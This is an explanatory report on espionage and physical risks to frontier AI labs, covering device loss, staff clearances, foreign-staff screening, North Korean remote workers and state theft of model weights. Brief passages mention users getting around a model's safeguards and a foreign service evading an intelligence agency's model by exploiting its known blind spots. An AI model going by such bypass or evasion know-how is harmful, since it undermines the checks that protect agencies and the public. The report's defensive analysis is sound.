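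When an employee loses a laptop, specialists recommend disabling the employee's account, checking that the disk is encrypted and erasing the company's data remotely, according to IT Brew's *A checklist for when a laptop goes missing*. Remote erasure works only if the laptop goes online again, so some companies block any device that has been offline for a set period, such as 30 days. Blocking a device protects the company's network but doesn't delete the files on the machine.

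The American telecommunications company Verizon studied 12,195 data breaches between November 2023 and October 2024. Only 149 of them, or about 1.2 per cent, involved lost or stolen assets, and the number has tended to fall each year. Rob Hughes, the security chief at the company RSA, told IT Brew that he doesn't worry much about a missing laptop, because encryption and passcodes are now standard.

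He may be right about ordinary losses, but Verizon's figure is a share of breaches across many organisations, so it doesn't measure the danger to a researcher whose laptop a state adversary has targeted. If a company loses 200 laptops and encryption protects the data on all of them, the losses may not cause a single breach. If a spy copies a laptop's data in a hotel room and leaves the laptop on the desk, the owner may never report anything. The total would also be the same if foreign agents had taken three of the 149 items to get at a lab's code.

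Hughes suggests asking who lost the device, because the chief executive's laptop calls for a different investigation from one that belonged to someone setting up a conference booth. He also recommends checking what else was in the bag. A thief who gets a badge and a login token with the laptop may be able to use them to enter the building or the account before anyone cancels them.

### Attacks and threats against staff

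Staff at AI companies also face physical danger, and not only from foreign states. In April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors accuse him of setting fire to a gate there and then going to OpenAI's headquarters. Henrys reports in *Man charged with attempted murder after Molotov cocktail thrown at home* that, according to security staff, he tried to hit the glass doors with a chair. He allegedly threatened to burn the building down and kill everyone inside.

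Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Prosecutors describe his motive as opposition to AI and have not accused him of working for a foreign government. They say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses.

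Security teams have to protect these addresses and executives' travel plans as carefully as business secrets. The NPSA advises people at high risk to vary their routes and departure times and to make sure at least one other person knows where they are. An itinerary that helps the security team find an executive would also help an attacker, so few people should have it.

In the Gulf, Iranian forces openly attacked Amazon data centres during the 2026 war, in what observers believe were the first wartime attacks on commercial data centres. For a time, millions of people in cities such as Dubai and Abu Dhabi couldn't pay for taxis, order food or check their bank balances on their phones, according to HotNews.ro's *Mesajul amenințător al Iranului pentru companiile americane din Orientul Mijlociu*, a Romanian summary of The Guardian's reporting.

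At the end of March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened to strike 18 companies in the region if Iran's senior commanders came under attack, and told the companies' employees to leave immediately, according to i24NEWS's *IRGC threatens strikes on US tech giants across the Middle East*. The list in NewsX's *Google, Apple, Microsoft Under Iran’s Threat* includes Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Nvidia and the Emirati AI company G42. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the list, but their field staff could still be at risk because they often work in other companies' buildings, and Oracle or Microsoft may run the data centre they are visiting.

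In October the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council renewed the threat, saying Iran would attack cables, data centres and AI facilities in the region if the war escalated sharply again, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). He threatened American-owned data centres again at the end of November, according to CircleID's *Iran Threatens US-Owned Data Centers in the Middle East if War Resumes*. The earlier strikes make these threats credible, although there seems to be no confirmed report of a frontier lab employee being hurt. Employers with staff in the Gulf should decide in advance what would prompt them to bring those staff home, since flights may stop once an attack begins.

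### An example: a week at a customer's site in the Gulf

Suppose an engineer from a frontier lab spends five working days with a customer in the Gulf. At home she can search the lab's shared code, read research discussions and open several customers' files, though a real company might choose different rules. She needs only a small part of this access to fix the customer's system.

Two weeks before she leaves, her manager confirms that the work can't be done remotely. The security team checks the latest threats and arranges for her to work in the customer's offices rather than its data centre. It also books a flexible return ticket and agrees with her that she will leave if Iran announces an imminent attack. The team blocks her usual account for the week, including her access to the internal AI assistant. She can still use the lab's model over the internet but can't access its weights.

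| What she has with her | What it gives access to | What the company checks on return |
|---|---|---|
| Loaner laptop | One customer's project files, through a temporary account | Seals, serial number and signs of malicious software |
| Loaner phone | Calls, messages and a temporary email address | Installed programs and connections |
| Login token | The temporary account, together with her password | Whether she ever let it out of her sight |
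| The customer's login | The customer's system, on the customer's computer | Whether the customer's access records match her working hours |
| Her own knowledge | Anything she remembers and might discuss | Who asked about secret work, and what she answered |

An employee flies abroad to do a job for a customer, taking a travel laptop and a temporary account. When she lands, a customs officer takes the laptop into another room for 20 minutes. She calls the security team, which closes the account. She can no longer trust the laptop, so she does the rest of the job on the customer's computer and finishes a day late. If the officer copied the disk, he got one project's files. If she had brought her usual laptop, he might have got years of messages and a way into the shared code.

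On Wednesday, a man at the customer's office twice asks the visiting employee how her lab trained its next model. She declines to answer and writes down his name. He may just be interested, but the security team can check whether he has asked her colleagues the same thing.

After she returns, the team finds the seals intact and no malicious software. It wipes the laptop anyway and keeps it for public demonstrations, because its checks could have missed a change to the firmware. She gets her normal access back with a new password and tells the team about the man's questions. The following week, someone tries to log in to the closed account with its old password. The engineer had saved that password only on the loaner laptop, which she stopped using as soon as the customs officer returned it. The team concludes that someone probably copied the disk during the customs inspection.

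## What rules cover engineers who work inside military and intelligence agencies?

An engineer who works inside an American intelligence agency must follow government rules that don't apply to most of her colleagues at the lab. The government must approve both her and her employer before she sees classified information, which it has formally decided to protect for national security reasons. She must then report foreign trips and close foreign friends for as long as she keeps her clearance. These rules are meant to protect the government's secrets and do little to protect the lab's model weights or research.

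### Who does this work at OpenAI?

In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the classified network of the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department (Rai, *OpenAI signs pact with Pentagon to deploy AI models on classified network*). President Trump had recently decided to bar federal agencies from using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over safeguards. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* promises forward deployed engineers with clearances and "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop".

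OpenAI looks for government engineers who already have a TS/SCI clearance. Top Secret (TS) is the highest of the three classification levels, above Secret and Confidential. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence material that agencies further restrict to people they have approved for it.

OpenAI's *Strategic Delivery Lead, Intelligence Community* describes a job running projects that include analysing intelligence, managing its collection and studying cyber threats. The job involves up to 50 per cent travel and work in the secure facilities of agencies such as the CIA and the NSA. OpenAI strongly prefers candidates who have already taken a full-scope polygraph, a lie-detector test that covers personal conduct as well as espionage. OpenAI's *Strategic Delivery Lead, DoW CDAO* describes similar work at the Pentagon, and its *Forward Deployed Security Engineer* describes a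 job protecting the AI systems used in such projects from the customer's site.

At OpenAI, an Industrial Security team handles the paperwork and the secure rooms. The *Personnel Security Specialist* listing describes a job processing clearance requests, arranging visits to government sites and explaining to employees what they have to report. The job involves a "high-volume" queue of cases, so OpenAI probably has more than a handful of people in the clearance system. A more senior post, *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)*, includes the authority to stop work that would break the rules.

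Some government work is unclassified. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon had approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work after months of security testing. An engineer who supports only that product may not need a clearance, and without one she wouldn't have the reporting duties that come with it.

### How does a company get a facility clearance?

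The main rule for contractors is Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (eCFR, 2020). It requires a company to have a facility clearance, a decision that the company itself may have access to classified information.

A company can't apply for its own clearance. An agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it for work that requires classified information. eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* sets out the other conditions. The company must exist under American law, be located in the United States and have a record of honest dealing. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of detecting insider threats all need personal clearances. Other directors who could influence the classified work must get clearances or accept a formal board decision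 excluding them from it.

OpenAI very probably has a facility clearance, because its engineers normally couldn't do classified work unless the company had one. Its job advertisements don't mention a facility clearance, but the rule forbids companies to use one for promotion.

Officials also check for foreign ownership, control or influence that could let an investor obtain classified information or disrupt a classified contract. Suppose a foreign state's investment fund buys a minority stake in a lab. If the fund has no right to a board seat, a board resolution certifying every year that the fund can't reach classified information may be enough. If the fund can appoint a director but doesn't control the company, officials may require a formal agreement and at least one outside director who is an American citizen with a clearance. If the fund does control the company, officials may require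 it to hand its votes to American citizens with clearances. A company that refuses an acceptable arrangement loses its clearance.

The check also covers debts and foreign income, so officials could ask a lab that relied heavily on sales to one foreign government to find other customers. If officials think it necessary, they can require a plan for keeping employees who aren't American citizens away from information they aren't allowed to see, with separate badges, escorts or work areas.

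### How does the government decide whether to trust an engineer?

The company must first show that the engineer needs access for a particular classified contract. She proves her citizenship, gives her fingerprints and fills in a long questionnaire about her life. The company's security officer may check that the form is complete but may not use her answers for anything else, so the company can't use them to decide whether to trust her with its own secrets.

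Investigators compare an applicant's answers with official records and may also conduct interviews. A Top Secret clearance requires a higher tier of investigation than a Secret clearance, and some agencies add a polygraph.

Trained officials then judge the results under the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The Director of National Intelligence issued them as Security Executive Agent, the official who sets clearance policy. The 13 guidelines cover matters such as money, drugs, foreign influence and misuse of computers. Officials must weigh the good and the bad in the applicant's whole life, though one serious problem can be enough to refuse a clearance.

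Officials who decide on security clearances must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, which is almost the reverse of the rule in a criminal trial. Prosecutors have not shown that any Saudi official told Abdulrahman Alfozan to record OpenAI's meetings, and a jury would have to give him the benefit of the doubt. A clearance official could refuse him solely because of his messages with a Saudi royal, if those messages created a heightened risk of pressure on him.

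The government says it doesn't discriminate by national origin, but foreign relatives can count against an applicant, depending on the relationship and the country. Deep ties to the United States count in the applicant's favour. DOHA, the Pentagon office that hears clearance disputes, refused one applicant from industry because of foreign influence. He had applied in September 2023 and had waited 23 months for a statement of the government's concerns. His wait helps explain why OpenAI advertises for people who already have clearances, though one disputed case doesn't show how long most people wait.

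People who aren't American citizens can get only limited access to classified information, and only when they have rare skills that a project urgently needs. This access doesn't cover Top Secret or intelligence information. As a Saudi citizen, Alfozan could not have got the TS/SCI clearance that OpenAI wants for its government engineers, but he could still work as an engineer elsewhere in the company.

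Under the government's version of least privilege, an engineer with a clearance can read classified information only if she has also signed a confidentiality agreement and needs that particular information for her work.

### What must she report afterwards?

The government keeps checking people after it clears them. Under continuous vetting, computers regularly search official records for signs of trouble. These searches might find an arrest or a bankruptcy, but they are unlikely to reveal a new friend who asks about work, so the system also depends on what employees report about themselves and each other.

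A directive from the Security Executive Agent (2017) sets reporting duties for everyone with access to classified information. Before a private trip abroad, an employee must submit an itinerary and generally get approval. If she changes her route, she must report it within five working days of her return. Agencies set their own rules for official trips.

DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting* reports more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 facilities. The Defense Department gave its contractors extra time to prepare, until August 2022. DCSA's *SEAD3 Reporting Desktop Aid for Cleared Industry* tells contractors to ask their government customers about travel reporting for staff with SCI access, so an engineer at two agencies may have two sets of instructions.

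Whether a cleared employee must report a foreign contact depends on the relationship. In the playground scenario from OpenAI's training, she wouldn't have to report a foreign parent who only says hello. She would have to report the friendship if the two exchanged personal information or came to feel a personal obligation to each other. She must report any contact, however brief, with someone she suspects of working for a foreign intelligence service.

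People with Top Secret access must also report foreign bank accounts, property and business interests, a foreign flatmate who stays more than 30 days, and an unusual gain of $10,000 or more. Linwei Ding founded a company in Shanghai without telling Google. If he had held a Top Secret clearance, he would have had to report the company to the government, though he might have lied about it there too.

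Employees must also report worrying behaviour by cleared colleagues, such as unexplained wealth or a refusal to follow security rules. Their companies must pass on damaging information about cleared staff, but not rumours.

None of this makes a person trustworthy. Wei Sun, who took his Raytheon laptop to China despite a warning, had a clearance.

### Secure rooms and separate networks

Someone who works in a government building follows the host agency's procedures for classified information. People may read and discuss sensitive compartmented information (SCI) only in approved rooms, called SCI facilities. A company can have such rooms in its own offices, and OpenAI's special programmes manager is responsible for getting them approved and keeping them ready for inspection.

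Classified work also takes place on separate networks. The Pentagon has one network, NIPR, for unclassified work and another, SIPR, for information up to Secret. An engineer who finds a fault in a model on a classified network can't email the conversation to her colleagues in San Francisco. She may have to reproduce the fault with harmless data, or discuss it in a secure room with a researcher who has a clearance. This is probably one reason OpenAI promised cleared researchers as well as engineers.

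Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports that OpenAI will deploy its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud, on data-centre computers rather than on devices in the field. That leaves fewer places where someone could seize a machine with a model on it. A network cut off from the internet still needs its own copy of the weights, which the government's security may protect better than the company protects the original.

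### What do the rules leave unprotected?

Part 117 applies to information that the government has classified. It doesn't matter how valuable or dangerous other information is.

| What a spy might want | Do the rules on classified information protect it? |
|---|---|
| An agency's classified documents | Yes |
| An agency's sensitive but unclassified documents | No, though other federal rules apply |
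| Model weights on a classified network | Indirectly, through the security of the network |
| The same weights on the company's own servers | No |
| An unpublished training method | Only if the government has classified it |

Government inspectors regularly review whether a contractor is protecting classified information. A lab could pass such a review even if hundreds of employees could copy its best model. The researchers who design that model don't need clearances, and those without one can visit Beijing without telling the government.

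A lab can't get security clearances for all its researchers. According to the eCFR, a contractor may request only as many clearances as its work requires and may not build a "cache of cleared employees". To vet everyone with access to frontier models, the government would have to change these rules or create a different kind of screening.

A few of the duties extend further. A contractor must report attempts to elicit information from a cleared employee, and the requirement isn't limited to classified information. If a stranger at a trade fair presses a cleared engineer about her lab's next model, the company may have to report it. The company must also tell the FBI about possible espionage at any of its locations, which could include a recorder in an ordinary conference room. But if the stranger questions a researcher without a clearance, these duties don't require a report unless the company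 has reason to suspect espionage at one of its sites.

### Why might a field engineer be a better target than a researcher?

A researcher may know how an unreleased model works, and an intelligence analyst knows what her agency uses AI for. A forward deployed engineer may know something about both, so anyone who recruited one could get both kinds of secrets in a single operation.

The two kinds of information can also be more useful to a foreign service together than separately. Suppose an agency uses a model to pick out intercepted messages for analysts to read. A foreign service that knew only this couldn't easily evade the model. If it also knew that the model tended to overlook a certain kind of phrasing, it could write its messages that way. The engineer would be well placed to know both, because finding such faults and reporting them to the lab is part of her job.

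A field engineer is, however, harder to recruit than most of her colleagues. She has been through an investigation, the government continues to check her records, and she has to report any new foreign friend who becomes close. A spy who wanted only a training method would do better approaching a researcher without a clearance. A field engineer is most attractive to a state that wants to know how American agencies use AI, and she may be one of relatively few people who can explain that.

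How much the engineer knows about unreleased models is uncertain. OpenAI wants its delivery leads to be a "bridge" between frontier research and the agencies' work, which suggests regular contact with researchers, but the role doesn't require full access to either. The company could tell her what the next model will do for her customer without explaining how it was trained. It could also keep her company account from opening research documents while she works at an agency. Part 117 doesn't require either step, so the company can decide whether to take them.

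The best-documented cases of theft and targeting at AI companies, including those of Ding and Alfozan, did not take place at a customer's site. The danger to engineers inside agencies is therefore inferred from what those engineers know and from how spies have treated defence contractors. Public cases would be a poor measure of the danger anyway, because companies report suspicious contacts to the government, which has good reason to keep the reports secret.

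## Should AI companies screen or exclude foreign staff?

American AI companies would lose many of their researchers if they excluded foreign staff, and they would still be exposed to spies who are American citizens. Screening people based on what they can access is easier to defend. But a check at hiring would probably have passed both Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan, so companies also have to notice changes in employees after hiring them.

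### The case for exclusion

Several Trump administration officials call the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a national security weakness and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing, Mint reported. Officials have also considered barring foreign employees of American labs from the most advanced models. Industry objections kept that idea out of a June 2026 executive order, according to a report in The Information that Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites.

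Eleven US senators went further in January 2026, though for the government's national laboratories rather than private companies. They urged the Energy Secretary to ban Chinese citizens from working there, according to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026). They argued that China's security laws force its citizens to help the intelligence services, and that vetting can't protect against a government that puts pressure on people abroad.

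The concern about pressure is serious because a background check looks at what someone has already done. An honest researcher can pass it and still give in two years later, when an official visits her parents in China. But a ban on Chinese citizens wouldn't affect a researcher who has become an American citizen, and she may have parents in China too. Such a ban also wouldn't have stopped some of the best-known insiders. Ahmad Abouammo, who worked for Saudi Arabia inside Twitter, was an American citizen, and Peter Williams, who sold hacking tools to a Russian broker, was Australian.

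Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, wants stricter background checks. He says he is 90 per cent sure that spies are already inside the labs. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* reports that Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called this claim irresponsible. A company could tighten its checks without accepting Coxon's claim.

### What would the companies lose?

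The labs don't publish how many of their employees are foreign, so the available figures describe the whole field. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure includes people who have since become citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so a ban on foreign citizens would affect a smaller share. *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (Oschinski et al., 2025) reports that most people in the United States with doctoral-level AI expertise are foreign-born, and that immigrants founded two-thirds of the top AI start-ups.

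Two accounts of the Chinese share of AI researchers give the same figure, 38 per cent, but disagree about what it measures. Both draw on the think tank MacroPolo's count of authors at leading AI conferences. Antena 3 describes the figure as the Chinese share of top AI researchers working in the United States, just above the American share of 37 per cent. Just Security describes it as the share of all the conference authors who took their first degree in China. On either reading, China is a major source of the people the labs want to hire, but the figure doesn't measure the labs' own staff or their citizenship.

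Many foreign staff could find work elsewhere. China recruits researchers through state programmes such as Qiming, and *America is still beating China in the AI race*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, warns that the United States could squander its lead by pushing Chinese talent out. The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues that when the government denies a scientist a research grant on security grounds, she keeps her idea and has more reason to take it to someone else. This applies even more strongly to an AI lab's employee, who would leave with every training method she remembers.

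A supporter of exclusion could answer that a researcher who leaves can pass on only what she knew when she left, while a spy who stays can pass on each new method. That is a good reason to dismiss a spy, but a poor reason to dismiss hundreds of people because one of them might be a spy.

### When does sharing technology with a colleague count as an export?

Under the US Export Administration Regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. If a chip design needs a licence for China, for example, the company also needs one before it shows the design to a Chinese engineer in California. The rule doesn't count permanent residents as foreign. Alfozan became a permanent resident in 2020, so the rule would not have restricted what OpenAI could show him.

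How far the rule applies to AI is unsettled. A January 2025 regulation extended export controls to some model weights, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models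 off for everyone.

Espionage by employees doesn't seem to have prompted the order. Amazon had raised concerns that users could get around the models' safeguards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. Four days later he withdrew the requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that the law didn't require a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

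The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the order, so it left no general licence requirement for foreign staff at AI labs, but it showed that the department could impose one at very short notice.

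The older rules can still apply to a model's output. If an employee tests whether an unreleased model will help someone build a chemical weapon and the model answers correctly, the answer may be controlled information. If it is, the company has released it to that employee. Nationals of some partner countries can receive certain technology without a licence, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exception. Each licence application covers one person and includes a résumé, and the employee must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. The separate rules on military technology are even stricter, and the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

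### What does anti-discrimination law allow?

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, which covers ancestry as well as birthplace. Immigration law also forbids most discrimination by citizenship status in hiring and firing, and protects American citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. An engineer on a temporary work visa doesn't have that protection, but she can still complain of discrimination by national origin.

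Both laws make exceptions for security requirements that the government imposes. OpenAI can therefore require a clearance for an engineer who will work inside an intelligence agency, even though only citizens can get that clearance. Ordinary research jobs have no such requirement, so a lab that rejected every applicant of Chinese origin for them would very probably break the law, even if it sincerely feared spies. Export rules would be a weak defence, because they may require a licence for a particular person but don't require a company to hire only Americans.

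After Alfozan's arrest, his lawyer, William Pernik, told a reporter, "Where someone was born is not evidence of anything," in The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026). This goes too far, since a Saudi intelligence officer may find it easier to approach a Saudi engineer. But birthplace is such weak evidence that an employer can infer almost nothing from it about a particular person, and relying on it harms thousands of innocent people. During the first Trump administration, the Justice Department's China Initiative charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and dropped nearly all the charges, according to Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026).

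### Screening by access instead of nationality

In July 2026 two legal researchers, Khawam and Schnabel, proposed a middle course in which every lab with foreign staff who might see controlled information would have a technology control plan. Such a plan sets written rules on who may use which technology and under what conditions, and covers physical security, computer security, training and staff screening. Defence contractors and chip makers have used these plans for decades.

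Khawam and Schnabel would match each employee's screening to the harm she could do.

| What the employee can do | How the company screens her |
|---|---|
| Most ordinary work | Checks her immigration status and looks for her name on government lists |
| Query unreleased models, or test models for cyber or weapons dangers | Also reviews her substantive contacts with certain countries |
| Move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards | Also uses a detailed questionnaire, criteria adapted from government clearances, and continuing checks |

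The phrase "substantive contacts" comes from the rules on military technology and covers regular travel to a country, continuing contact with its agents or nationals, and lasting business or financial ties. A researcher who was born in Shanghai but has no such ties would raise less concern than an American who runs a company there. The plan also calls for recording employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that no stored file contains. The two researchers accept that labs may need to bar Chinese nationals from certain weapons tests altogether, but not from using models in general.

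California law makes screening harder. An employer that pays an outside firm to investigate an applicant must tell her the nature and scope of the inquiry, get her written permission and let her request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could do the sensitive part of the check and give the lab only a recommendation. They also want Congress to override the state's procedural rules for a narrow set of jobs.

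This is the riskiest part of the proposal. An applicant who can't see the report can't correct a mistake in it, such as being confused with someone of the same name. People who are refused a government clearance can at least dispute the decision, and a lab's applicants would need a similar way to dispute a rejection.

The levels also fit some jobs badly. A forward deployed engineer who uses only released models would get the lightest check, even if she knew a lot about how a government agency used them. A lab would have to consider its customers' secrets as well as its models when deciding how much harm an employee could do.

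### Would a check at hiring have caught Ding or Alfozan?

Google hired Ding about three years before his first known upload, so even a perfect check at hiring couldn't have found the theft or his dealings with start-ups. It could have shown that he had links with China, but a large share of the people in his field have such links. A second review in early 2023 could have found much more. By then Ding had spent months in China, and a question about outside jobs would have forced him to disclose the job offer or lie about it.

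Alfozan would have looked like a strong candidate when OpenAI hired him in July 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026), he had studied at MIT and Berkeley, worked at Meta for five years and been a founding engineer at a San Francisco delivery start-up. These details come largely from his LinkedIn profile. The newspaper says he earned his master's degree before joining Meta, while Hindustan Times' *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI employee caught planting a recording device* says he earned it in 2025. An ordinary background check would resolve such discrepancies, but they have little to do with spying.

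More relevantly, the same check could have found that in 2023 Alfozan became a venture partner at Raed Ventures, an investment firm in Riyadh, at about the time a Saudi prince became a partner there. The firm announced this publicly. Many engineers advise investors, so this would have been a poor reason to reject him, but it would have given OpenAI good reason to ask what he did for the firm and to keep him away from its own dealings with Saudi Arabia.

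Alfozan also said on a podcast that he hoped to return to Saudi Arabia one day, as many people who work abroad hope to return home. He said the crown prince had advised him in 2016 to build up expertise in the United States first. In October 2026, the Los Angeles Times described the episode as recent, so OpenAI probably couldn't have heard it before hiring him.

The alleged behaviour that most directly suggests bugging, such as asking where executives met, came more than a year after he joined. OpenAI also could not see some of it, because he allegedly used his wife's chatbot account to ask about building a recorder.

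### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, including five foreign agents, and uses a check that catches 80 per cent of agents and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and real checks may be much worse.

The check flags four of the five agents and 2 per cent of the other 4,995 employees, which is about 100 people. Each of the roughly 104 people flagged has a 4/104 chance of being an agent, or just under 4 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for any employee before the check. The check therefore narrows the search considerably, but about 25 of every 26 people flagged are innocent.

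A second check helps if it uses different evidence. If it were as accurate as the first, it would leave about three agents and two innocent people flagged. But if both checks looked for travel to China, the second would flag most of the same people.

The same calculation works for a ban on one nationality. Suppose that 1,500 of the staff come from the country in question and four of the five agents are among them, an assumption that favors the ban.

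| Method | People flagged or excluded | Agents among them | Agents missed | Chance that one of these people is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | about 104 | 4 | 1 | about 4% |
| Two independent checks | about 5 | about 3 | about 2 | about 62% |
| A ban on one nationality | 1,500 | 4 | 1 | about 0.3% |

The ban catches no more agents than the single check and removes 1,496 innocent people. The ban would compare better with the check if the check actually caught only one agent in ten, which could happen if the agents had been trained to pass it.

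A company should therefore treat a flag as a reason to ask questions or to limit access for a while, and should never dismiss someone because of a flag alone. It also needs enough staff to follow up on flags. Military Times reported that the Pentagon's inspector general found two people monitoring 27,000 research awards for ties to adversaries. Careful screening is more practical for a small group. If only 200 employees can copy the weights, the same check would wrongly flag about four of them, few enough for a small team to investigate properly.

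### Watching behaviour after hiring

Unlike a check at hiring, monitoring can detect a change in someone who was honest when she joined. It also lets the company ask an employee to explain specific conduct, such as downloading 500 files on a Sunday, instead of judging her on something she has little control over, such as having a brother in Tianjin. Monitoring is easier to defend against a claim of discrimination because a company can apply it equally to everyone who does the same job.

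AI labs have begun to invest in vetting and monitoring their staff. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own employees, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic told the newspaper that it combines strict vetting with access controls and monitoring. It has not published how many employees these measures flag or how often the suspicions are justified.

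False alarms are a bigger problem in monitoring than in hiring, because monitoring never stops. If a system wrongly flags one employee in 1,000 each working day, a lab with 5,000 staff gets five false alarms a day, or about 1,250 over 250 working days. After dismissing so many, the security team may also dismiss a real one. David Cattler, who until September 2025 led the agency that vets people for security clearances, told Military Times that automated tools should support human analysts, who can judge context and intent.

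Monitoring also catches people late. By the time an employee downloads files she doesn't need, she may already have read the most valuable ones. A check at hiring can prevent access in the few cases where there are already warning signs.

### North Korean workers under false identities

Hiring checks are most useful against applicants who lie about who they are, such as the remote workers whose wages help fund North Korea's weapons programmes. The law firm Holland & Knight, in Mondaq's *Hidden In Plain Sight*, cites an estimate that these schemes bring in $800 million a year.

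The employer posts a laptop to an address in the United States, where an accomplice keeps it plugged in alongside many others. The worker controls it from abroad, so he appears to be in the country. In October 2026 the Justice Department announced that authorities had searched more than 40 such suspected "laptop farms" in Texas and seized about 187 laptops and other devices, according to The Korea Times' *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (2026). The scheme involved more than 70 American companies. In July, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, had warned that such workers also steal data and cryptocurrency.

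The security company Recorded Future studied a group that sent as many as 60 job applications a day under at least 22 false identities. The group seems to have got into at least ten organisations, according to ITPro's *‘The scale of PurpleDelta’s operation is easy to miss’*. In interviews, the applicants copied the questions into ChatGPT and read out the answers. Once hired, they recorded internal meetings and, the researchers say, took source code, which a worker who only wanted a salary would have little need to do.

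There seems to be no public case of a North Korean worker getting a job at a frontier lab. Anthropic has come closest to reporting one, writing when it registered to sell shares that it had "been targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", as Constantin reported. Anthropic described only attempts to get hired and named no country.

A video that spread in April 2026 showed an interviewer asking a suspected North Korean applicant to insult Kim Jong-un. The applicant pretended not to understand and ended the call. The test is easy to run, but an honest applicant might also hang up at such a strange request, and an employer who used it only on Korean applicants would be singling them out by national origin. Asking every new employee to collect a laptop in person and show an identity document is fairer and harder to get around.

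Recorded Future also advises companies to check again after hiring that the worker and the laptop are where they should be. This is easier for labs that require staff to come to the office, because a worker secretly based in Pyongyang couldn't meet that requirement for long. The labs' contractors may have no such rule, and outsiders used Claude Mythos through the access of a contractor's worker.

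## Is security at the leading AI companies good enough to stop a state?

Security at the leading AI companies is probably not good enough to stop a leading cyber power that made a lab's model weights one of its top priorities. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) judged that no company could yet reach the level of security meant to stop such an attack, and no frontier lab seems to have claimed to have reached it since. The labs' unpublished methods are even harder to protect. It is less clear how the labs would fare against a more routine state operation, because outsiders can't inspect most of their defences.

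### What would "good enough" mean?

The answer depends on what the lab is protecting, from whom, for how long and at what cost. A lab might guard its model weights well and still lose a training method because an employee discusses it over dinner. A defence that stops a criminal gang may not stop an intelligence service that can bribe an employee, tap a phone line and tamper with a delivery of servers.

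The length of time a secret needs protection matters because states can try again. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run a standard operation more than 100 times a year, though they have many targets besides AI labs. If a lab would stop nine in ten such operations and a state makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. A real attacker would also learn from its failures. However, a training method that competitors will work out in three months needs protection for only that long.

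A state may find it much cheaper to steal a model than to train one. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with up to $10 million for a standard state operation. The real gap is probably wider, because a state can reuse hacking tools it has already paid for.

### RAND's five security levels

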